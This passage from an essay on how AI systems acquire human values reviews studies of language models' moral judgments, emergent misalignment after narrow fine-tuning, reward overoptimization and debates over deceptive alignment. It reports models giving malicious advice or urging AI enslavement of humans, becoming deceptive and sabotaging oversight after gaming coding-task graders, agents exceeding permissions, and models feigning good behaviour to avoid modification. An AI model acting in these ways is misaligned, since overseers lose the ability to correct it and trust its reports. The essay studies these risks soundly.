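| Copied a classmate's notes about the final exam | −1.3 | −2.4 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |

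People mildly approved of someone running on the course in order to win, which is just taking part in the race. GPT-4o-mini gave this almost the lowest possible rating, much as it did for the shortcut.

Dillion and colleagues replied that many of the reworded scenarios were too odd to test anything, such as one in which someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People found the reworded scenarios more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them. After adjusting for the confusion and disagreement, the researchers found that the models' extra error on the reworded scenarios fell from 1.08 points to 0.44 and was no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 pairs, the true figure could still be as high as 1.08, and the marathon scenario isn't confusing. Dillion and colleagues' own new scenarios are better evidence for their side, because these also changed the meaning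 of the originals and the models' errors on them were not reliably larger.

Larger models also seem to match human moral judgments more closely. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with people on moral dilemmas. On its fitted curve, a model with ten times as many parameters comes about 20 per cent closer to human preferences, though size accounts for only half of the variation between models.

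A correlation of about 0.9 on new scenarios is strong evidence that a system can learn which acts people condemn without having evolved social instincts, felt pain or been cheated.

But a model can reach the same verdict as people without attributing the same motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either reports it or stays silent. Five models and two groups of people, 125 in one and 742 in the other, rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Most of the models, like the people, rated the doctor's character higher for reporting the fraud. But the smaller group of people thought the doctor who reported it was no keener to help others than the one who stayed silent, and rather more hostile towards colleagues. All five models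 rated the doctor who reported it as more helpful, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, and showed no consistent rise in hostility. Wu and Dreher don't know whether the difference comes from the training text or from post-training.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) found a different confusion, between moral and economic value. In the sentences it used, people's moral ratings had almost no correlation with economic value (0.05), but several models' ratings of the two were positively correlated, at 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.73 for a small Qwen model. Ordinary tests could easily miss such problems. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and complain that existing evaluations mainly check whether a model's judgement of a prepared scenario matches people's.

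### Which people the answers resemble

Nearly all these comparisons used American or European participants. In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Henrich and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's models and compared the answers with those of people in 65 countries. The models' answers were closest to those of people in the United States and similar countries. The more a country's culture differed from American culture, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of about −0.7. We would expect this pattern if models learn their answers from text, because English-language text from rich countries is heavily over-represented online.

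Later studies find a less consistent pattern. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' moral stances with surveys from many countries. Some models matched local views in much of the world, but none did well everywhere, and some large versions of Llama had correlations with the survey results near or below zero.

Dillion and colleagues also tested models on 36 questions about family and gender from a 2022 survey of 32 countries. They asked the models to predict how people in a particular country had answered, whereas Atari and colleagues had looked at the models' own answers. GPT-4.1's predictions correlated with the national averages at 0.60, and Llama 3.3's at 0.50. The survey data came out after both models had finished training, although earlier rounds of the survey were available.

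The models weren't always most accurate for Western countries. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States, Italy and Hungary, but its five worst countries were Denmark, France, Taiwan, Greece and Japan. Llama was most accurate for India and South Africa. The Western tilt returned when the researchers gave Llama the age, sex, education, religion and other details of 16,000 real respondents and asked it to answer as each of them. It was then most accurate for people in Iceland, Germany and the Netherlands, and its five worst countries included India and South Africa.

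The correlation with individuals' answers was only 0.28, perhaps partly because it's hard to predict a person's values from such details. In the ultimatum games, too, age, sex, wealth and schooling explained very little of the variation within a society.

How well a model reflects the range of human opinion also depends on how researchers ask. When Dillion and colleagues put the same question to a model hundreds of times, the spread of its answers poorly matched the spread of human opinion. When they asked what share of people would choose each answer, most models matched it considerably better. A model can therefore contain much information about moral disagreement that doesn't show up when it is asked only for its own answer.

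### Representing, stating and acting on values

A model *represents* a value if it contains the information needed to predict what people with that value would approve of. It *states* a value if it endorses the value in its own answers. It *acts on* a value if the value influences what it does, including when nobody has mentioned ethics. A novelist who writes a convincing murderer represents the murderer's values without stating them or acting on them. Most of the research above concerns representing and stating values, and some of it conflates the two.

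Beren Millidge, who sees values as linguistic concepts, thinks people's values also begin as representations. In his account, a child learns what "honesty" means much as a language model does, by predicting what she will hear and see. Praise and other rewards give words such as "good" pleasant associations, which spread to concepts that often occur nearby. This could explain why people's political opinions come in bundles. Someone who likes one of a party's policies, and keeps hearing it mentioned with another, may come to like the second too, even if the two are logically unrelated. Millidge thinks the body's basic rewards provide little guidance once people are fed and safe, so they ask themselves what they *should* do and get the answer mostly from their culture.

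He predicts that an AI trained on human text will form human-like concepts of value more or less automatically, but that getting the AI to act on them will be harder. The studies of moral ratings support the first prediction reasonably well.

Millidge's theory probably overstates the role of language in forming human values. If the concept "sister" produced the aversion to incest, people's beliefs about who their sisters are should predict that aversion best. Lieberman and colleagues found that years of living together mattered more. Callous children hear the same words as their classmates but care less about what the words refer to. Rewards may also be less scarce in comfortable lives than Millidge assumes, because a person can win or lose other people's approval many times a day. Language could still supply most of the content of adult values, while innate rewards influence which values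 a person adopts.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered *emergent misalignment*, in which a small amount of narrow training makes a model behave worse on many unrelated subjects. They further trained, or fine-tuned, GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AIs should enslave humans.

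*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate as 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the difference must have come from the intention the examples implied.

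*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in OpenAI models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When GPT-4o had been fine-tuned on incorrect car advice and was asked for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Safety training made little difference to the effect in GPT-4o. It also appeared in a reasoning model that received only a score for each answer, with higher scores for worse advice. A score carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers suggest that the training draws on something the model already represents.

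To find out what that might be, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Of the 2.1 million features, one they named the "toxic persona" had the strongest influence on misalignment. Adding this feature to the activity of the original GPT-4o made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made the bad answers rarer.

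Picking one feature out of 2.1 million takes log₂ 2,100,000, or about 21 bits. A very short instruction could therefore describe much of the change in the model's behaviour to someone who already had the model and the list of features, although the values themselves would take far longer to describe. Reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward is a similar case.

The misaligned models must have kept most of what they had learned about human values. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment from the model they had trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples, which is too few to teach a network human morality from scratch. They also found that such examples needn't have anything to do with ethics.

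Some of what language models learn from text is about villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four openly available models on harmful advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions became misaligned, compared with less than 0.5 per cent for models fine-tuned on good advice. They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind this change, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers with the same content did. The models' conduct apparently changed more reliably when the training examples had the form of answers they might give.

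Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). One explanation is that bad examples serve as evidence about what sort of character is speaking, so training on them changes that character everywhere. Another is that some of the adjustments that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

Nadaf's results favour the explanation based on character. In a model that had not yet had any harmful fine-tuning, he found a pattern of activity that distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked this pattern during fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the result is less informative. He studied only one model, and its answers didn't reproduce the difference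 that Betley and colleagues had found between insecure code and code for a security course. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, and this worked even when the activity came from the version that had only been pretrained.

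Most of these experiments measure how models answer questions, so they are better evidence about stated values than about conduct. Wang and colleagues report that models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight after learning to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks. The models' answers didn't become broadly misaligned, so a questionnaire about values could have missed the problem.

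If an AI agent exceeds its permissions to finish a task, rewards for finishing tasks are a more plausible cause than ignorance of the rule. Language models can readily explain why an employee shouldn't exceed her authority, but such rewards could still teach them to cross limits whose purpose they can describe.

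## How complex a value specification for AI has to be

*Value specification* is everything designers must provide, in code, data or feedback, for an AI to acquire the intended values. An adult's values may take billions of bits to describe, but designers needn't write out the full description if the AI can get most of the information elsewhere. They do have to supply more than a record of what people approve of, because a language model that can explain a rule may still break it.

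### What designers have to add

Let L be a learning algorithm together with the learner's starting state, R its reward function, D its experience and V the values it ends up with. Running L on D with rewards from R produces V, so anyone who can describe those three things can also describe V:

K(V) ≤ K(L) + K(R) + K(D) + c

As before, K is the length in bits of the shortest description, and c is a small constant for the instructions that combine the pieces. If designers already have the algorithm and the data, they have only the reward function left to add:

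K(V | L, D) ≤ K(R) + c

Suppose it takes a million bits to describe the learning algorithm, 10 trillion to describe the experience, and 16,000, or about 50 lines of code, to describe the reward function. The learned values could then take billions of bits to describe, even though the reward function is short. Unlike AlphaZero, which learns only from its own games, a learner with rich experience can have values that are complex in the strict sense.

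The inequality holds for whatever values result, so it doesn't guarantee that a short reward function exists that leads to the values designers want. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of 100 bits or less, so with a fixed algorithm and fixed data, reward functions of that length can lead to fewer than 2¹⁰¹ different sets of values. If all of those are bad, designers need a longer reward function or different data. The data aren't entirely fixed, because a learner that acts chooses some of its own experience.

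It also matters how exact the reward function has to be. If a fraction *f* of the reward functions that designers might try would lead to acceptable values, then picking out an acceptable one takes about

−log₂ *f* bits

If one in a thousand works, that is about 10 bits, and if one in 10³⁰ works, it is about 100. Claim (c), that the innate details matter little, means that *f*, the fraction that works, is large for learners like us. Designers could then have little to get right even in a 5,000-line reward function, whereas even a 50-line one would be demanding if *f* were tiny.

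### Three routes

Designers could write human values down, recreate a human childhood for the AI, or let it learn what those values are from the human record and then make it pursue them.

| Route | What designers supply | Length | What a small mistake might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the values down | A full description of V | As long as the values themselves | Omit one value and spoil the rest |
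| Recreate a childhood | A brain-like learner, innate human rewards and a human-like upbringing | Perhaps 16,000 to 1.6 million bits for the rewards, plus the upbringing | Produce an adult without sympathy |
| Learn from the human record | Text and other data, plus a signal that picks out the values to act on | Possibly very short, once the model has learned from the data | Pick out something similar, such as approval instead of welfare |

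Nobody has a serious plan to write out human values in full, and Yudkowsky's example of a civilisation without boredom illustrates how one omission might ruin the attempt. The written principles that some AI companies give their models belong to the third route, because they refer to values that the model can represent rather than spelling them out in full. Ten thousand words of English contain perhaps 60,000 bits, and an instruction such as "be honest" is short only because the model has already learned what honesty is.

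Recreating a childhood is closest to what Pope recommended on AXRP. Even if the rewards can be specified briefly, the upbringing can't. By age 20 a person has been awake for about 117,000 hours, many of them among people who treated her as a child and responded to what she did. Designers would have to provide or simulate something similar for a learner without a child's face or body. If they left out sympathy, they might get an adult who knew the rules but didn't care about them. Even a perfect copy would have only human values, and plenty of people behave badly when they have power over others.

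Designers have the least to specify when an AI learns values from the human record. Picking GPT-4o's "toxic persona" out of a list took only about 21 bits, and picking a kind persona from the same list would take the same number, so both good and bad values take little information to specify this way. In practice, designers use ratings and sample answers, which are less direct and have to distinguish the intended target from similar ones. Suppose raters press a thumbs-up button whenever an answer makes them happy. "The person is happy" and "the person pressed the button" are then always true together in training, so the ratings can't distinguish them, and the two are about equally simple for a model that understands both.

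The written record also includes a lot about AI, from fictional robots to technical papers on models that scheme against their developers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that models can pick up tendencies from such descriptions, so predictions of misbehaviour can be partly self-fulfilling. A model that learns about human values from this record may therefore also learn that AIs don't share them.

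### A short program can be hard to find

Description length measures how long a program is, not how hard it is to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits on one line, but a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

Byrnes raised this problem in December 2023 in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply to an essay by Pope and Nora Belrose, another machine-learning researcher. He guesses that the innate drives behind compassion and similar feelings would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode to write down. Pope and Belrose emphasize that innate drives are simple, but Byrnes responds, "Who cares if there's a simple solution, when we don't know what it is?"

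A reward function is probably easier to find than an encryption key, because a nearly right function might produce a nearly decent learner, while a nearly right key fails completely. Designers could then improve the function step by step. But they would have to train and test a learner at each step, and a fault such as missing sympathy might show up only when the learner could exploit others without being caught.

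Some shard theorists are reassured that evolution found workable rewards without planning, which suggests to them that the rewards don't need to be very precise. But evolution wasn't aiming at human values, which are just the ones it happened to produce. One sceptic compared this to a gun that has fired one bullet. We can expect it to fire another, but not to hit the first bullet with the second. In the same way, imprecise rewards may give an AI some set of values, but we shouldn't expect those values to match ours.

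In the exchange about reversing AlphaZero's reward, Byrnes wouldn't accept that a brain-like AI would learn its reward function unless the commenter could explain how. The commenter later suggested that the AI's ordinary learning algorithm could learn it from the right data. But an algorithm that learns a reward function needs a signal to correct its errors. If that signal comes from people's judgements, designers are relying on the human record instead of copying innate rewards. That may be the better approach, but the simplicity of innate rewards is then not an argument for it.

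Byrnes makes the same objection to an argument about *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and its scores then train the main model. The hope is that the reward model will capture innate human drives accurately because those drives are simple. Byrnes replies that it captures the preferences of adults, which differ from innate drives. He suspects that the innate drive behind laughter involves hormone levels and little-studied signals in the hypothalamus, and knowing this would tell us almost nothing about which jokes an adult finds funny. He allows that RLHF might capture adult preferences well, but its supporters would have to show that directly.

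### The case that AI is easy to control

Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. In the passages that Byrnes quotes, they point out that most people take on the values of their culture fairly well, even though parents have only crude tools such as example, reward and punishment. Developers can choose everything an AI sees, adjust any connection inside it, and reset its memory to repeat a test, so Pope and Belrose argue that developers should get better results than parents do.

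Byrnes thinks this gives parents too much credit. He argues that children already have evolved drives to fit in and to imitate people they admire, so praising parents because their children grew up kind is almost as absurd as praising them because their children grew four-chambered hearts. The research on callous children partly supports him. Developers may have better tools than any parent, but an AI won't start out wanting approval unless somebody works out how to build one that does.

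Some of the optimists' arguments also assume that future AI will resemble today's language models. Pope and Belrose say that if an AI were secretly planning murder, training would tend to dismantle the circuits responsible and repurpose them. Byrnes answers that a person can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain overwriting it. He expects powerful AI to be more like a brain, which goes on learning as it thinks. Such a system would start to change as soon as it was put to use, even if developers had already tested it. Byrnes finds both optimistic and pessimistic accounts plausible for AI trained like current language models, and he takes no side between them.

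For language models, the evidence on moral judgements gives the optimists a better argument. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett asks whether researchers who expected alignment to be hard should reconsider, since GPT-4 follows instructions and respects moral limits fairly well. He doesn't say they thought AI would never understand human values.

Their usual reply is that understanding what people want was never the hardest part. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* predicts that an AI will easily work this out, but will care about things that merely coincide with it during training. The standard comparison is to people who use birth control, who understand how reproduction works but want sex without it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that a network's bias towards simple solutions helps it stay capable in new situations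 more than it helps it stay well behaved. A system with a poor grasp of physics makes wrong predictions that expose the fault, but a system can make accurate predictions without caring about people.

Pope's answer to the comparison with evolution is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't favour people who valued it. A language model acquires the concept of human welfare before developers start to reward its outputs. I think this is an advantage over evolution, but it isn't enough on its own, because the model also has the concept of a thumbs-up button, and the rewards are consistent with valuing either one.

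### Judging outcomes and achieving them

Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. If so, an AI's understanding of what is good should keep up with its abilities as it becomes more powerful.

Reward models are often small additions to much larger systems. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) reports that reward models with as few as 400 million parameters rival models over 175 times larger at predicting preferences about reasoning and safety. But these small models are themselves language models and rely on what they have learned from text. Their size is therefore evidence that a system that already has the concepts needs little additional information to specify the values V, or formally, that K(V | M) is small, where M is the pretrained model.

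Judging answers that somebody else wrote is also easier than withstanding a system that searches for answers the judge will like. Millidge acknowledges this weakness. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. When they generated many answers and kept the one that a small model liked best, the improvement in the true score was roughly

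*d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* increases with the number of answers they chose from, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score therefore rises at first and then falls. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the best result would come from choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among 24 million would be no better than picking an answer at random.

Millidge also points out that an AI can act cautiously by assuming that any outcome it is unsure about is bad. This works if inaction is harmless and the AI can tell when it is unsure. The second condition may not always hold. GPT-4o-mini, for example, strongly approved of campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners, and nothing in its score indicated doubt.

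His theoretical reason is that checking a mathematical proof is easier than finding one. But the answers to many practical questions are hard to check. A buyer can easily say that she wants software nobody can break into, but she and the seller may both be unable to confirm that a program meets that standard. A voter may know what sort of country she would like but not whether a particular law will help create it. An AI's overseers often have to judge plans before the outcomes are known.

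Millidge's other two reasons come from human life. He thinks people rarely mistake bad situations for good ones, and that their problems mostly come from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it. Slavery seems to be a counterexample. He could reply that slave traders judged correctly by their own values, but then it matters a great deal whose values the AI learns, and he doesn't say whose it should learn.

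Small children know what they want long before they can get it. But they have innate rewards, so they want things before they can describe them. A language model learns in the opposite order, and can describe what people want before it has any reason to provide it. Children are therefore weak evidence about language models.

### Whether good aims come first

Even a model that behaves perfectly in training might have a goal other than the intended one. In *deceptive alignment*, a model behaves well because it expects its developers to change it if it doesn't, and it plans to pursue its real goal later. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that this is unlikely because the model would have to develop long-term goals and an awareness of its own situation before it understood what its trainers wanted. If it understands what they want first, training can make it care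 about the intended goal while it has no other goal to protect.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supports part of the premise. He argues that models learn early what people mean by helpfulness and honesty because pretraining uses so much human writing, but that a model can know what these words mean without being motivated by them. Wheaton's order of events makes deception less likely, but his conclusion also depends on training attaching the model's motives to the right concept. Later training on long tasks could still give the model new goals.

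A related argument in forum discussions is that if the descriptions of an honest model and a deceptive one differ in length by at most 1,000 bits, a modest amount of data should be enough to determine which one training produces. But data can separate two hypotheses only if they predict different things. The child in the earlier example could favour the narrow rule only because the broad one predicted that she would see other cases too. A perfectly deceptive model behaves exactly like an honest one in training, so no number of training examples changes the odds between them.

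The result then depends on the starting odds. Suppose the honest model is 10 bits shorter than a deceptive one, and each extra bit of length halves the chance that training produces a given program. The honest model is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as that rival. But if there are 1,024 rivals of the same length, each with a different secret goal, they are together as likely as the honest model. Nobody knows the real numbers, and training doesn't favour short programs in exactly this way. So we can't use the simplicity of human values to rule out deception without estimating how simple the alternatives are and how many there are.

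### Evolved intuitions as the target

Designers also have to decide which of a person's values to aim for. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley proposes defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that people have because of evolution, including the intuitions about fairness that let them live together. He intends this definition for AIs that are already nearly aligned and study human values in order to serve them better. He admits that much of evolutionary psychology today consists of plausible but untested stories, so his proposal provides only a definition of human values and a field in which to start studying them.

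Evolved intuitions give only a *partial ordering* of possible futures, which ranks some above others but leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose the options are human extinction, a society that puts individual rights first and a society that puts group cohesion first. There are six ways to rank these without ties. Our intuitions put extinction last, which leaves two rankings, and Dearnaley would accept either. An AI that follows these intuitions still needs some other way to choose between the two societies.

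Dearnaley adds that one description of human values fits in the genome. The genome sets an upper bound on the information in values defined this way. But although anyone can download a human genome, designers can't use it as a specification, because nobody can work out from it what people want.

A commenter objected that human nature includes tribalism, ambition and a taste for dominance, so copying it into an AI wouldn't make the AI safe. The commenter also argued that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual idea that is unlikely to follow from evolutionary psychology. Dearnaley answered in part that the AI shouldn't have human drives of its own. It should want people to do well by their own values, and self-preservation shouldn't be one of its final goals. This addresses the AI's own ambition, but not what it should do when people want to dominate each other.

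On tribalism, Dearnaley replied that with eight billion people, nuclear weapons and the risk of extinction, it makes sense to count the whole species as the tribe. I agree, but people reach that conclusion by reflecting on the modern world. They didn't inherit it from ancestors who evolved in small groups. Dearnaley also relies on reflection when evolved wants, such as those for sugar and fat, have become harmful. In those cases he would have the AI consider what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which is close to Yudkowsky's older proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*. Much of the target therefore consists of values that people endorse on reflection, not just the ones they inherited.

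The same commenter asked why designers should aim for human values when they could select AIs that are helpful and self-sacrificing. A narrower target could have a much shorter specification, because an AI that reliably avoided killing or deceiving people wouldn't need to share their taste in music. It would still need to understand people well enough to know what would harm them.

### Innate motives or endorsed values

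Jessica Taylor, who has written about why alignment may be difficult, thinks people use the word "values" for both their inbuilt motives, which evolution shaped, and what their culture teaches them to endorse. Developers can train a model to predict what people will say about their values, but Taylor doubts that this captures what people want, since children learn what they are supposed to say. She expects people to resist a future run by an AI that optimises for human approval. She suggests inferring people's real motives from how they plan and act.

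Her distinction is useful, but it leaves out values that people learn and then sincerely hold. Americans seem to learn to like consonant chords from the music around them, and their enjoyment is real. Many people who oppose slavery would make sacrifices to prevent it, although their ancestors may have accepted it. An AI that served only inbuilt motives would dismiss such values as insincere. If it relied only on what people say, it couldn't tell these values from ones people merely profess. Designers therefore need evidence of what people will make sacrifices for, as well as what they say they value.

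Philosophers have other reasons to doubt that inherited values are the right target. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that evolution shaped our values to help us reproduce, not to track moral truth. The paper compares this to learning that someone gave you a pill to make you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. Some philosophers apply the argument only to selfishness, retribution or favouring our own species. Others apply it to all moral values, which would leave designers with no values to aim for.

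Dale and Saad acknowledge that these arguments are very controversial, but the arguments still make it risky to fix an AI's target permanently at the values evolution happened to give us. The possible targets also differ in how easy they are to state and to use. "Whatever the true moral theory endorses" takes only a few words to state, but nobody knows how to measure it. Researchers can measure human preferences with surveys and experiments, but these include the preferences of sadists. Dale and Saad favour a kind of parliament, in which several moral views influence the AI's decisions.

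Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has suggested copying a single innate motive. At a conference in August 2025, he said developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother caring for her baby was the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how developers would do this technically.

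A single drive such as maternal care should be easier to specify than a full set of human rewards, and concern for someone else's welfare is a better start than ambition. But maternal care in animals depends on hormones and proxy cues. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb within hours of its birth and then rejects other lambs. Designers would need a cue that covered everyone and couldn't easily be faked, and they would still have to write down the rest of the drive, which is the problem Byrnes describes. They would also have to decide how far the AI should defer to people, because a good mother often overrules a small child, and most adults wouldn't want an AI to overrule them like that.
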